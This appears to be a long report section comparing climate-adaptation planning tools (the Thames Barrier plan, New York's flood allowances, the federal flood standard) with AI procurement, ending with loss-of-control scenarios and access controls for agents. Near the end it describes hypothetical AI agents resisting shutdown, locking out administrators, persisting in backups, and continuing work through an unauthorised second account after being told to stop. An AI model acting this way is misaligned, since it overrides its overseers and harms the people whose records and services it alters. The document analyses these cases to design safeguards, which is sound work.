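The Environment Agency used much the same approach to plan London's flood defences, which protect 1.42 million people, before the Dutch paper appeared. Central London lies behind the Thames Barrier, a row of movable steel gates that operators close against storm surges from the North Sea. The barrier opened in the early 1980s, and its designers meant it to provide full protection until 2030. In 2002 the agency began planning for the rest of the century, and it published its plan in 2012.

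Reeder, who was then at the agency, and Ranger list four thresholds that the project identified before it compared any options:

- the walls and embankments reach their limit;
- the barrier no longer protects against a surge with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year;
- the barrier reaches its engineering limit even with modifications;
- mean sea level has risen by 5 metres, at which point London might have to retreat from parts of the flood plain.

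To see which thresholds mattered this century, the project needed a worst case. Experts first put the maximum plausible increase in extreme water levels by 2100 at 4.2 metres. Further modelling cut it to 2.7 metres and gave a most likely figure of 90 cm. Reeder and Ranger report that the new numbers refined the plan without changing its recommendations for near-term decisions. That is good evidence for the approach, since the worst case had fallen by more than a third.

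The plan therefore recommended making the most of the existing system and postponing the largest decision. It also included no-regret measures, which are worth their cost in every scenario considered. Emergency response is one, since London needs it however fast the sea rises.

The current version offers seven options for the end of the century. According to the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, four have very similar balances of cost and benefit: upgrading the barrier, upgrading it later with the help of flood storage on four marshes, and building a new one at either of two sites downstream. The other three add locks for ships and a second set of gates, at the present site or one of the new ones. Current projections don't justify their cost, but the agency expects to need a barrier of this kind by 2120 whichever option it chooses now.

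The table compares the dates in the original plan with the current ones.

| What happens in the estuary | What the agency and its partners must do | Date in 2012 | Date now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walls downstream of the barrier no longer give the required protection | Raise some by 30–60 cm | 2040 | 2040 |
| Walls upstream let through too few high tides, so the barrier closes too often | Raise some by about 50 cm | 2065 | 2050 |
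| Planning and building a successor to the barrier can wait no longer | Choose one of the options | 2050 | 2040 |
| The barrier no longer gives the required protection against storm tides | Have the chosen option running | 2070 | 2070 |
| Walls upstream are too low again | Raise some by a further 50 cm | 2100 | 2090 |

The agency treats the heights as fixed and changes only the dates. An owner who rebuilds a riverside wall this year can design it for the height required in the next phase, even though nobody knows exactly when that height will be needed. New projections may bring the deadline forward, but they won't make the finished wall too low for its phase.

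One trigger is the number of times the barrier closes. The agency's limit is an average of 50 closures a year, because engineers need time between closures to maintain the gates. An average is a better trigger than a single year's count because one year can be exceptional. Carbon Brief reported that the barrier had closed 173 times, over 50 of them in the winter of 2013/14, but that winter's extraordinary river floods and storms did not mean that London needed a new barrier at once. Brand and Haigh describe a tool that projects future closures by simulating many combinations of sea level, tides, surges and river flow.

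Closures count towards one of ten indicators. Others cover sea level, the condition of the defences, the number of people and homes at risk, and public attitudes. The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* explains that staff review the indicators every five years and update the plan every ten. The first full review found that sea-level rise had accelerated. According to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, this finding led the agency to bring the upstream work forward by 15 years. The agency also moved the choice of a successor from 2050 to 2040, to leave enough time for planning and approval before construction.

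Even 2040 may be too late. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that agency officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. According to The Greenwich Wire's (2026) summary of the report, officials expected closures to reach 50 a year by 2035, 15 years before the deadline for the higher walls that should reduce them. A new barrier could take as long as 30 years to build and cost at least £20 billion. With a 30-year build, work would have to start in 2030 to finish by 2060, and would have had to start in 2020 to finish by 2050. The agency says it is assessing its options, and in August it also added a summary of its 15-year monitoring review to the plan's web page.

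Monitoring gave London decades of warning, and the agency can move the dates again, but a trigger only helps if it leaves enough time to complete the action it sets off. To stay flexible, the agency also needs rights to land for every option until it chooses one, including within areas of 4 and 7 square kilometres where demand for land is very high.

### A flood height from a table

The Thames project took six years and cost about £16 million. Reeder and Ranger say a planner can do a rough version of the steps first and add detail later, but somebody designing a fire station will rarely do even that. *The 'last mile' for climate data supporting local adaptation* (Celliers, Máñez Costa and colleagues, 2021) points out that finer projections alone have not closed the usability gap either.

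The form that reached ordinary building specifications is the design allowance, an amount that a designer adds to a present-day figure to allow for climate change. A central body does the analysis once and publishes the results in a table. New York City's *Climate Resiliency Design Guidelines*, for buildings and infrastructure that the city pays for, contain a good example. The designer starts with the base flood elevation, the height that a flood with a 1% chance of happening in any year would reach on the site. To this the designer adds freeboard, a safety margin, and an allowance for sea-level rise. In version 4.1, from 2022, the additions in inches are:

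| End of the asset's useful life | Sea-level rise | Total for an ordinary facility (12 inches of freeboard) | Total for a critical facility (24 inches of freeboard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2039 | 6 | 18 | 30 |
| 2040–2069 | 16 | 28 | 40 |
| 2070–2099 | 28 | 40 | 52 |
| 2100 or later | 36 | 48 | 60 |

A fire station is due to open in 2030, with a useful life of 50 years, on a site with a base flood elevation of 11 feet. Because it is a critical facility that will last until 2080, the designer adds 52 inches, which gives a design elevation of 15 feet 4 inches. An ordinary city building with the same lifespan on the same site needs only 14 feet 4 inches.

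The designer needs a flood map, an expected lifespan and a list of critical facilities, but doesn't need to know anything about climate models. The result is a height that can go straight into a specification. English planning guidance also bases its allowances on how long a development will last. It assumes at least 100 years for housing unless there is a specific reason to use another period, so a developer can't avoid the allowance by not stating a lifespan.

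The table is convenient because it hides a choice about risk. Its sea-level figures come from projections that the city's scientific panel published in 2015. For the 2080s, the panel gave a middle range of 18 to 39 inches and a high estimate of 58, and the table uses 28. If the sea rose by 58 inches and floods rose with it, the 1% flood would reach 6 inches above the fire station's design height, despite the 24 inches of freeboard. Deciding that the middle of the range was safe enough may have been sensible, given what extra height costs, but a designer who only looks up the total won't know that anyone made that decision.

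The Thames plan makes the corresponding choice explicit by dividing the estuary into 23 areas and publishing a policy for each. In most of central London the policy is to reduce the risk further. On the outer marshes it is generally to keep the defences at their present level and accept more frequent flooding, because few properties would benefit from more protection.

Allowances also go out of date. The projections behind the New York table were already seven years old when version 4.1 came out. A designer has no reason to question a figure in an official table, so an old allowance can stay in use long after scientists have revised the projection it was based on.

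### Evidence that the tools changed what people built

On the Thames, the pathways have so far most clearly affected plans and deadlines. The programme that manages the defences under the plan has cost £450 million since 2015, according to the Institution of Civil Engineers' *Thames Estuary Asset Management 2100 Programme (TEAM2100)*. But the plan's first phase, which runs to 2035, is mainly maintenance and preparation. Ageing walls and gates would have needed much of that work anyway, so the spending is a poor measure of the pathways' effect.

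The agency has been more specific in local planning. The Greenwich Wire reports that the agency has warned against ground-floor homes in planning applications near the barrier, and that the council's draft plan now proposes taller buildings on the riverside, although local groups had hoped for low-rise development. This connects flood risk to the shape of particular buildings, but the buildings are still proposals, and the agency might have given the same advice without a pathways plan.

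Elsewhere, many projects go ahead with hardly any climate information. *Ready-to-use?* (Jagannathan, 2019) reviewed projects around the world that use ecosystems to help people adapt. It found that 65% used either no information on expected climate change or only broad projections unrelated to the local setting. Most also did not track their results, so it is hard to tell how much climate change they could cope with. The review covers one kind of project and doesn't test whether an allowance would have improved them, but it suggests that a project team can easily leave out the future climate when no figure is prescribed.

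A mandatory allowance has a more direct effect, because a builder who ignores it can lose permission or funding. For the same reason, it attracts opposition over its cost.

### The Federal Flood Risk Management Standard

In 2015 President Obama created the Federal Flood Risk Management Standard, which sets a design allowance for federally funded construction. Projects must stay out of flood-prone areas or be able to withstand current and future floods, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Flood Risk Management Standard (FFRMS)* (2024). Agencies could calculate the future flood level from climate science, use the level of a flood with a 0.2% chance of happening in any year, or add freeboard to the base flood elevation, two feet for most projects and three for critical ones. The freeboard option is even simpler than New York's table, but it ignores lifespan, so a building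 meant to last 20 years gets the same two feet as one meant to last 80.

President Trump revoked the order in August 2017, ten days before Hurricane Harvey reached Texas. President Biden restored the standard in May 2021. That August, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) began to apply it to some of the projects it funds, according to *FEMA Reinstates Federal Flood Risk Standards* (2021), a notice from the home builders' trade association, NAHB. The full rules were not ready until 2024. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) then required new or rebuilt homes that it funds to stand two feet above the local flood level, and enlarged the zones where this applied. The association of American floodplain managers, ASFPM, praised the rule in *‘A Win for Flood Resilience’* and hoped that states and cities would follow.

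Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. In March FEMA (2025) announced that it had stopped implementing the standard, which it said would reduce burdens on communities and let them rebuild sooner after disasters. On 9 July 2026 HUD proposed to rescind most of its own rule, as Orrick's *HUD proposes rollback of 2024 floodplain standard* (2026) reports. *Trump Administration Rescinds Flood Rule that Saves Homes, Lives and Taxpayer Dollars* (2026), by the campaign group Union of Concerned Scientists, describes a proposed rule despite its headline, and adds that FEMA had not yet proposed a formal repeal of its version. So in July 2026 the standard was still in both agencies' regulations, but FEMA had not applied it for more than a year.

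Presidents created, cancelled, restored and again cancelled the same allowance within ten years, far less time than the houses it covered would last. They disagreed about how much to spend now to avoid flood damage later, which is a legitimate political question, but their reversals did not follow changes in the flood projections. The reversals were a problem for builders, because whether they had to add the two feet depended on who was president when they applied for money.

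### Getting a distant scenario into a specification

New York's guidelines contain most of what is needed to build a distant scenario into a specification. A named body sets the figure, so the designer doesn't have to defend it and can't look elsewhere for a lower one. The rule depends on how long the asset will last and how much harm its failure would do, both of which the designer can find out. Designers who have nothing better to go on also need a default, like the 100 years used for English housing.

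Revising the figures is the hardest part to get right. Each figure needs a date or trigger for updating it, but a contractor can't build to a number that keeps changing. The Thames plan therefore fixes the heights and moves the deadlines. A city that uses a table of allowances can instead apply each new edition to new projects and let projects already under way keep the old one.

Official bodies set the federal standard, which had a default and distinguished critical buildings from ordinary ones, and Obama's order provided for regular updates. These features didn't protect it, because it rested on executive orders, which the next president could revoke. A signed contract is harder to undo, because once it specifies 15 feet 4 inches, the builder must build to that height until the parties agree to change it, even if the table is later revised or withdrawn.

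These rules also benefit because the central body and the builder already know to measure the height of the floodwater. A surveyor can check a floor against that height, and the records from Southend go back to 1911. Engineers know from long experience that raising a floor keeps water out up to that level. The central body still has to estimate how high the water will come.

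## Why AI scenarios rarely reach a purchase

A designer in New York can look up in a table how high to build a fire station, but a procurement officer who has read the Take-Off scenario has no similar table for AI agents. This has at least six explanations, which call for different remedies. For example, the officer can wait if the danger is too far off, but a better scenario won't help if the officer has no authority to reject a product.

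### The danger lies beyond the contract

A catastrophe in the 2030s or 2040s might seem irrelevant to a contract that ends before it. A three-year contract signed in December 2026 runs to December 2029, or to December 2031 if the buyer uses two option years to extend it on agreed terms.

Forecasters disagree about how much will happen by then. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, revises its forecasts several times a year. One of its milestones is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for this milestone, the date by which he thinks it as likely as not to have happened, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group shortened its estimates slightly in the next update and sharply in November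 2026. The November update predicts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The researcher Ege Erdil expects a much longer wait. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, Erdil gave 2040 as a median for full automation.

These milestones differ, so the dates are not directly comparable. But the AI Futures Project's dates fall within the first three years of the contract, while Erdil's falls at least eight years after the extended contract ends. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that AI progress would accelerate enough for AI to surpass every human expert before 2029, so even a buyer who shares Erdil's view should allow for the possibility of such systems during the contract.

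These are all forecasts of what AI will be able to do, and none gives the chance of a catastrophe. But they do show that "it's too far off" is no longer a good general reason to leave AI risk out of a contract. Some of the harms in the British scenarios don't depend on a breakthrough, since agents delete documents even in Slow Burn.

Climate planners also act on distant forecasts. New York's designers allow for the sea level of the 2080s because the fire station will still be standing then. Unstable forecasts may be a bigger problem for an AI buyer than distant ones. In three months, Kokotajlo's median moved by about a year and a half, half the length of the contract. An officer who had tied a clause to the earlier date would have had to renegotiate almost at once.

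### Nobody can agree on a probability

Official risk lists rank dangers by likelihood and impact. A danger without an agreed likelihood may never be listed, and then nobody budgets for it. Readers can use British documents to check how far this applies to AI.

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, is the public version of a classified National Security Risk Assessment. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), also from the government, explains the method. For each risk, officials describe a reasonable worst case, the worst plausible version of the event excluding "highly unlikely extremes". They then estimate the chance of this scenario happening within five years, or within two for malicious acts, because those threats change faster. The likelihood score runs from 1, for a chance below 0.2%, to 5, for a chance above 25%. A pandemic from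 an unknown pathogen scores 4.

An older, undated description of the method, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), also set a minimum likelihood. A risk generally needed at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year, which the document wrongly converts to 0.00001% instead of 0.001%. An attack could instead qualify on credible evidence that somebody had the intent and the means, and that Britain was vulnerable. It is unclear whether the minimum still applies, since the lowest band of the current scale is "below 0.2%".

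A floor that low would exclude very little. Suppose an official put the chance of a serious loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside effective human direction, at only 0.1% over five years. That is about 0.02% a year, or 1 in 5,000, which is 20 times the floor. The older document also lists insufficient evidence to assess a risk as a ground for leaving it out, and this fits AI much better. According to the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), departments estimate the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards using data, modelling and expert analysis. For attacks, they weigh the attacker's intent and capability against the target's vulnerability. An AI agent that evades shutdown suits neither method well, because there is no long record of such accidents and no human attacker to assess.

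The UK government avoids the problem by classing AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge that gradually erodes security or the economy. *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers 26 of these and gives them no probability scores, on the grounds that probabilistic assessment works less well for such risks. Its entry on AI covers bias, disinformation, fraud, cyberattacks, job losses and the possible design of bioweapons, but doesn't mention loss of control.

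Officials have considered the loss of control over AI. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a web page that republishes parliamentary records, includes a question from February 2026 about whether the next national risk register would cover it. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied that the existing register referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has its own AI risk register, which includes loss of control. The 2026 guide still lists AI among the chronic risks, but the officials responsible for each acute risk must now show how AI could make it worse.

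In a 2023 debate on a House of Lords report about extreme risks, a member of the committee that wrote it said the system "has a bias against low-likelihood, high-impact risks" (Parallel Parliament, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate*, 2023). The member also complained that officials rarely thought more than two years ahead. The five-year period for accidents and natural hazards partly addresses that complaint.

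But climate change is on the same chronic list, also without a score. Asked about climate tipping points in October 2025, Jarvis again explained that the register covers discrete emergencies likely within two to five years (Parallel Parliament, *Climate Change*, 2025). English builders still have to allow for climate change, because an official body set a figure without waiting for agreed probabilities. So the lack of an agreed probability can't by itself explain why AI buyers have no safeguards to choose from, although it does make it hard to say how much a safeguard is worth.

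### Scenarios contain no action and no owner

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, argue that governments underuse AI scenarios because no step turns them into a statement of what a government must be able to do. One of their examples is an unreleased AI model that copies itself onto rented computers. Without knowing how likely this is, a government can still ask who would notice, which agency would take charge and what legal power that agency would have to shut the computers down. They also point out that no British body is responsible for answering these questions across departments.

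Their evidence for the diagnosis is limited. They tried their method on 13 of 65 government capabilities but didn't investigate why officials don't use existing scenarios. The parliamentary record does fit their account. In March 2026 the technology minister, Kanishka Narayan, was asked how departments coordinate their preparations for loss of control. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he replied that many experts took the possibility seriously and pointed to research at the AI Security Institute.

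The Chronic Risks Analysis, like *AI Scenarios 2030*, leaves its readers to get from scenarios to purchasing decisions. It suggests that an organisation pick several risks, write short scenarios that combine them, trace the consequences for up to 20 years and choose its three most important responses. A procurement office could hold such a workshop. But each office would start from nothing, and if they settled on different terms, a supplier would face a different contract from each.

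American cities provide some evidence that buyers will use AI contract terms if somebody writes them. The GovAI Coalition, a network with members from about 350 governments, publishes two documents for buyers. One is a fact sheet on which suppliers describe how they trained and tested their AI, and the other is a legal addendum that requires a supplier to plan for incidents, fix them and give the buyer a way to monitor performance. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) found city employees using language from both, though most cities picked out the items that mattered most to them. The documents deal mainly with ordinary failures, but their use shows that the lack of a ready-made clause is a real obstacle, and a fairly easy one to remove. Buyers still need a contract to put the clause in, and the cities got many of their AI tools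 without negotiating one.

### Buyers lack expertise, time or authority

Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024, for 60 to 90 minutes each. Most worked in IT or innovation departments, and only a few specialised in procurement or suppliers. The researchers also compared their answers with the cities' handbooks, policies and contract templates. They found the cities through personal contacts, which skewed the sample towards large ones, and they didn't interview suppliers or residents.

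All seven cities used AI from outside suppliers, and five had no capacity to build their own. Many employees did not know what to ask. One procurement specialist admitted to not really knowing the risks of AI. Another team bought a chatbot without discussing with the supplier that it might give false answers. A privacy specialist's department asked suppliers for performance figures but couldn't tell whether the figures were good. The available guidance deliberately leaves each city to decide what level of performance is acceptable.

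An earlier study, *A Snapshot of Artificial Intelligence Procurement Challenges* (Autio, Cummings and colleagues, 2023), had similar findings. The researchers interviewed 11 state and federal officials in early 2022, then discussed a draft with 25 more in two workshops. Officials said vague definitions of AI made contract language hard to draft. Google Cloud, which sells AI to governments, funded the work, and Autio and colleagues call it a starting point for discussion. Most of their interviewees already knew the technology, so the average buyer may know less than the study suggests.

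Better questions don't help much if suppliers won't answer them. Suppliers often cited intellectual property when they refused to give Johnson and colleagues' interviewees basic information, such as how accuracy varied between demographic groups or whether the city's data would train the supplier's models. Cities also had to sign a contract before they could use a paywalled system, and several employees regretted the terms after harm came to light. One city that struggled to reach its supplier discovered that its contract entitled it to five support calls.

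Whether a review could stop a purchase depended on the reviewers' authority. One city's official policy required an AI review before purchase. When a supplier told an IT director there that basic performance information was proprietary, the director turned the product down. In other cities, reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the supplier had failed to meet the city's standards. Those reviewers had the expertise to see the problem, so training alone would not have stopped those purchases.

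Cities also acquired a lot of AI by routes on which the procurement officer has little or no part.

| Route | What usually happens | Which terms apply |
|---|---|---|
| Full competition | The city publishes its needs, scores the offers and negotiates | The city's terms, as far as the supplier accepts them |
| Purchasing card | An employee buys a subscription below the cost threshold | The supplier's standard terms |
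| Free tool or donation | An employee starts using it, in some cities without telling anyone | Usually the supplier's standard terms |
| Another government's contract ("piggybacking") | The city adopts a contract that someone else negotiated | The existing terms, often unchanged |
| New feature in existing software | The supplier switches it on, often without notice | A contract that may predate the feature |

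In *Public Procurement for Responsible AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025), another paper on the same interviews, one official says, "We subscribe to a mountain of stuff on our credit cards." The case in the last row of the table is especially hard to control through procurement because nobody decides to buy anything, so none of the nine decision points comes up. Several employees also struggled to switch off AI features in software that their city depended on. A city in that position may keep the product well beyond the first contract, so the distant scenarios matter more to it than the contract's end date suggests.

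Johnson and colleagues conclude from nineteen interviews that cities acquire most of their AI outside formal competition. The interviews can't establish that, because the researchers did not count purchases, but they do show that AI arrives by other routes often enough to worry staff in several cities. One long-serving IT buyer said that the vast majority of the city's software purchases fell below the threshold for a competition.

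The employees in these interviews worried about bias, privacy and wrong answers, and none of the interviews was about catastrophic scenarios. But if a supplier won't tell a city how accurate its product is, the city is unlikely to get evidence of how an agent behaves when somebody tries to shut it down. This explanation has the most direct evidence of the six, though nearly all of it comes from American public bodies. A bank or a defence ministry, with its own security engineers and a larger budget, may get more information from suppliers.

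### Price and speed come first

Cost was central to the cities' decisions, and employees recalled rejecting several AI systems as too expensive. Speed also mattered, because an employee who had already settled on a supplier had little reason to want a months-long competition.

Cheap AI tools can receive less scrutiny than expensive ones. A procurement director told Johnson and colleagues that cities use cost thresholds to sort purchases by risk, assuming that the riskiest projects cost the most. That assumption is reasonable for school buses, but a free AI tool can still do serious harm. One city piloted generative AI for $5. An employee elsewhere used a free transcription tool that could have exposed residents' information. The data company Palantir gave New Orleans its predictive policing technology for free.

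The federal government has made similar bargains. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for the whole government, announced that each federal agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise for a year for $1. Such a low price makes withholding payment, one of a buyer's ordinary remedies, less effective because the supplier has almost nothing to lose. It doesn't show that the agencies gave up any safeguard in return. The supplier presumably wants the later, full-price contract, so the buyer has the most leverage before its staff come to depend on the product.

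Some cities review tools regardless of price. One sends even donations through a central review because a gift still comes with a contract and a description of the work. In another, an employee said that free tools go through the same assessment as any other. So low prices lead buyers to skip checks mainly where the rules tie checks to price, and a city can change those rules without any new information about AI.

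### The argument over framing

Researchers also disagree about what a buyer of AI is buying. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) describes a polarised debate between researchers who treat AI as a highly consequential software product and those who treat it as a transformation of society with unprecedented risks. A purchasing officer who accepts the first view can extend the usual IT review, but on the second view that review leaves out the most important danger.

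Critics of the catastrophic framing argue that it draws attention away from people AI already harms. Facial recognition has misidentified people, and researchers have found bias in predictive policing and questioned the validity of tools that score families for child welfare investigations. Victims of these harms can give evidence. An office that only has time to ask a supplier ten questions can't add one about hidden goals without dropping another, such as one about error rates.

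Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object on different grounds. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to unfold over decades because organisations take a long time to adopt a technology and rearrange their work around it. They favour policies that make society more resilient over drastic measures against a superintelligence. Rapid gains in capability don't refute their argument, which is mostly about adoption. The city interviews offer mixed evidence. Employees took up free chatbots very quickly, before anyone had approved them, but drafting a letter with a chatbot is very different from letting an agent run a benefits system.

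The usual reply is that many controls serve both camps. If staff can cut off an agent's access within five minutes, it matters little whether the agent has a bug, an attacker has hijacked it or it is pursuing a goal of its own. The GovAI Coalition's duties to plan for incidents and allow monitoring are equally neutral, so an officer can ask for all of these controls without taking sides.

The reply doesn't cover every control. Some safeguards need separate tests, since measuring accuracy for each demographic group won't reveal whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test, and a test for deception won't find a biased training set. Both take skilled staff, so here the two camps do compete for the same budget. There is little sign, however, that catastrophic risks are taking priority. Johnson and colleagues let their interviewees define risk in their own words, and the concerns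 those interviewees reported are about present harms. The AI entry in the Chronic Risks Analysis covers bias and job losses but not loss of control. The dispute may explain why researchers don't offer buyers a single list of demands, but it probably explains much less about procurement offices, where staff struggle to get either kind of safeguard.

### Where the comparison with climate holds

AI buyers can learn from climate adaptation only where the two problems are alike. One similarity is that researchers' results are too coarse to use in a specification. The security score of 1 in Take-Off describes the whole world in 2030, and a climate model's rainfall figure is an average over a whole grid box.

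Both also involve deep uncertainty. Kolt and colleagues argue that neither technologists nor policymakers can reliably predict what AI systems will be able to do or what harm they will cause, and that by the time anyone understands the effects it may be too late to act. They recommend adaptive governance, an approach taken partly from climate policy, in which rules change in response to new information. But they note that existing AI frameworks don't specify which information should lead to a change. It is unclear, for example, what the European Union would need to learn before it added a use of AI to its list of high-risk systems. They don't think this is necessarily a defect, because very detailed rules can't anticipate everything. A contract has to be more specific, like the Thames plan, which works because everyone knows how many barrier closures are too many.

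The mismatch between producers and users is perhaps the closest parallel. The groups that write AI procurement guidance tell cities which metrics to request but leave them to decide how much risk to accept, as the Met Office did with its probabilities. In both cases the experts had a respectable reason, since users should set their own tolerance for risk, but some users wanted a number and didn't get one.

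### Where the comparison breaks down

Climate scientists share a body of physics, and AI researchers have nothing comparable. The nearest thing is a set of scaling laws, which relate the computation used in training to the model's average error in predicting data, known as its loss. In simplified form:

L = a × C^(−b)

Here L is the loss, C is the amount of computation, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to past training runs. If b were 0.05, doubling the computation would lower the loss by about 3.4%. This helps developers plan training runs, but Kolt and colleagues stress that developers can't tell from the loss which abilities a model will gain. Their example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Terence Tao had expected to resist AI for at least several years. Earlier models solved 2% of the problems, but OpenAI's o3 solved more than 25%. By September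 2026, according to QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a harder set that the benchmark's makers added later.

A buyer can't downscale a model's loss the way a hydrologist downscales air pressure. Nobody has decades of measurements connecting that loss with the chance that an agent will ignore a shutdown command in a benefits office, and a relationship fitted to last year's models might not hold for next year's.

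AI also changes faster than the sea level at Southend, which rises slowly enough for the Environment Agency to review its indicators only every five years. Kolt and colleagues report that the computation used to train AI models grew by a factor of four to five each year between 2010 and 2024. If that continued through a three-year contract, training runs at the end would use 64 to 125 times as much computation as at the start. The Chronic Risks Analysis gives a higher rate, with computation doubling every three to four months, or growing by a factor of 8 to 16 a year. This uncertainty about the rate of change makes it harder to fix a height and move only the date, as the Thames plan does.

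AI risk also depends on what buyers and developers do. Climate change depends on human choices too, through emissions, but a town that lays a bigger drain doesn't change next year's rainfall. Kolt and colleagues discuss predictions that change the outcome they predict, such as house-price algorithms that influence house prices. An AI scenario can do the same. If it persuades enough large buyers to refuse agents without a reliable cut-off, developers have a reason to build one, and the scenario becomes less likely. The scenario's probability is therefore even harder to estimate, because it depends partly on the measures the estimate is supposed to justify. Unlike flood engineers, AI buyers can reduce the hazard as well as protect themselves from it.

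The most important difference is that the hazard can come from the AI agent being bought, whereas a drain protects a street from rain. The company that knows most about an AI model is also trying to sell it and may keep its properties secret, which is not a problem with rain. Many buyers may also depend on the same underlying model. Kolt and colleagues warn that a minor defect in such a model can spread to all the products built on it, so a hundred agencies with separate contracts could suffer the same failure on the same day.

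A buyer can't copy the simplest climate tool, adding a margin like the fire station's 24 inches of freeboard, because the hazard is inside the product. A model's trustworthiness has no unit in which to add a margin. But the buyer knows its own systems and can limit what the agent can reach. Kolt and colleagues expect AI systems in closed or weakly connected settings to pose less severe risks. Before the procurement officer writes the first draft, the programme office can set the number of databases the agent may alter and the number of payments it may approve without a human signature.

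## From a catastrophe scenario to a control

Besides limiting what an AI agent can reach, a buyer can watch for warning signs and prepare to intervene. Researchers have developed a method for each of the three, and one scenario can be used to compare them. In CyberChain Reaction, by Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux, organisations across the United States adopt an AI security system by 2027. In 2028 the system begins to treat human delay as a risk and any attempt to shut it down as a threat. It locks out administrators, and work at hospitals and ports slows drastically. People eventually take the affected systems offline, but the AI persists in backups and recovery is slow.

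A procurement officer needs a version of this scenario that fits the purchase. Suppose the agency pays benefits and wants an AI agent to update its case records. A supervisor tells the agent to stop, but the agent treats the instruction as a fault that keeps it from finishing its work and continues through a second account that nobody remembered giving it. By the time IT staff find the account, the agent has altered thousands of records, and correcting the payments costs the agency a hypothetical $40 million.

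### Limiting what the agent can reach

In November 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025). The playbook begins with the meaning of "loss of control", because published definitions conflict. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers risks from people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report includes only cases with no clear path to regaining control. When an AI coding agent wiped a database despite instructions to change nothing, the incident arguably met the European definition but not the report's, since people regained control easily. A buyer who put "loss of control" in a contract without defining it could end up arguing with the supplier over which definition they had agreed on.

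Stix and colleagues propose three degrees instead:

- **Deviation:** some harm or inconvenience that people can contain fairly easily.
- **Bounded loss of control:** great damage that people can contain only with difficulty, and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control:** permanent harm on the largest scale, such as human extinction.

They place scenarios on two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the AI system and the harm it has started. From 130 works they extracted 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and they kept the 12 whose outcomes were concrete enough to cost. The cost gives the position on both axes:

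score = 100 × log₁₀(loss in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

A loss of $1 scores 0 and a loss of $550 trillion scores 100. Deviation covers losses up to $1.4 billion, which scores 62. Stix and colleagues took this limit from a 2011 US government risk assessment and adjusted it for inflation. Eight of their 12 scenarios are bounded and four are strict. The table applies the formula to some of these scenarios and to the agency's incident.

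| Event | Estimated loss | Score | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency's incident (hypothetical) | $40 million | 52 | Deviation |
| An AI system steals money and uses it to bribe people | $3 billion | 64 | Bounded |
| The agency's incident at 100 agencies at once (hypothetical) | $4 billion | 65 | Bounded |
| CyberChain Reaction | $13.3 trillion | 89 | Bounded |
| An engineered pandemic kills 25–35% of humanity | $120 trillion | 96 | Bounded |
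| Human extinction | $543.5 trillion | 100 | Strict |

Stix and colleagues call the scale arbitrary, and it is a poor guide to how much worse one event is than another, because a tenfold increase in loss adds only about 7 points. They also used the same cost for both axes, because there is little literature on persistence, so all 12 scenarios lie on one diagonal and the second axis adds no information. Some of the costs are very rough. For CyberChain Reaction, they imagined a hurricane as destructive as Sandy or Maria hitting the entire United States, which gave a range from $1.28 trillion to $25.4 trillion. They did not estimate how likely the scenarios are.

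The degrees are still useful when making a purchase. A single agency's contract will mostly deal with deviations, which Stix and colleagues set aside after defining them. But if the same failure hit a hundred agencies at once, the loss would pass their limit for a national event. An officer can't tell from one contract whether that could happen, because it depends on who else has bought the model.

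Stix and colleagues are more practical about prevention. They look at three things outside the model that an organisation can decide for itself, because researchers don't agree on which abilities would let a model cause loss of control or how strong those abilities would have to be. The deployment context is the task and where the system does it. Affordances are what the system can reach, such as the internet or a database. Permissions are what it may do there. For example, an agent might be able to open a social media site but have no permission to post.

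The first step is to assess the deployment context. Stix and colleagues treat critical infrastructure, many military uses and AI research as high-stakes, and they would reject some uses outright, such as direct control of nuclear weapons. A benefits agency could also count as high-stakes, since the EU's cybersecurity directive lists public administration among its highly critical sectors. The agency then has to work out how a failure might spread to connected systems, and whether the remaining risk outweighs the benefit.

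Next, the agency goes through each affordance and permission, drops whatever the task doesn't need and narrows the rest. For the case-record agent, the result might look like this:

| What the supplier proposes | Does the task need it? | Resulting control |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the whole case database | Only to open cases | The agent's account opens only those cases, and the database keeps the old value after every change |
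| Permission to delete records | No | The agent can archive a record but not delete it |
| Ability to create accounts and passwords | No | Only IT staff can create them, on a system the agent can't reach |
| Internet access | Only to the supplier's service | The agency's network blocks every other address |
| Permission to change payments | Sometimes | A caseworker signs each change |

The third row deals with the second account in the story. IT staff would also have to search for accounts the agent already has, because a list of the access the agency meant to grant won't include a forgotten account.

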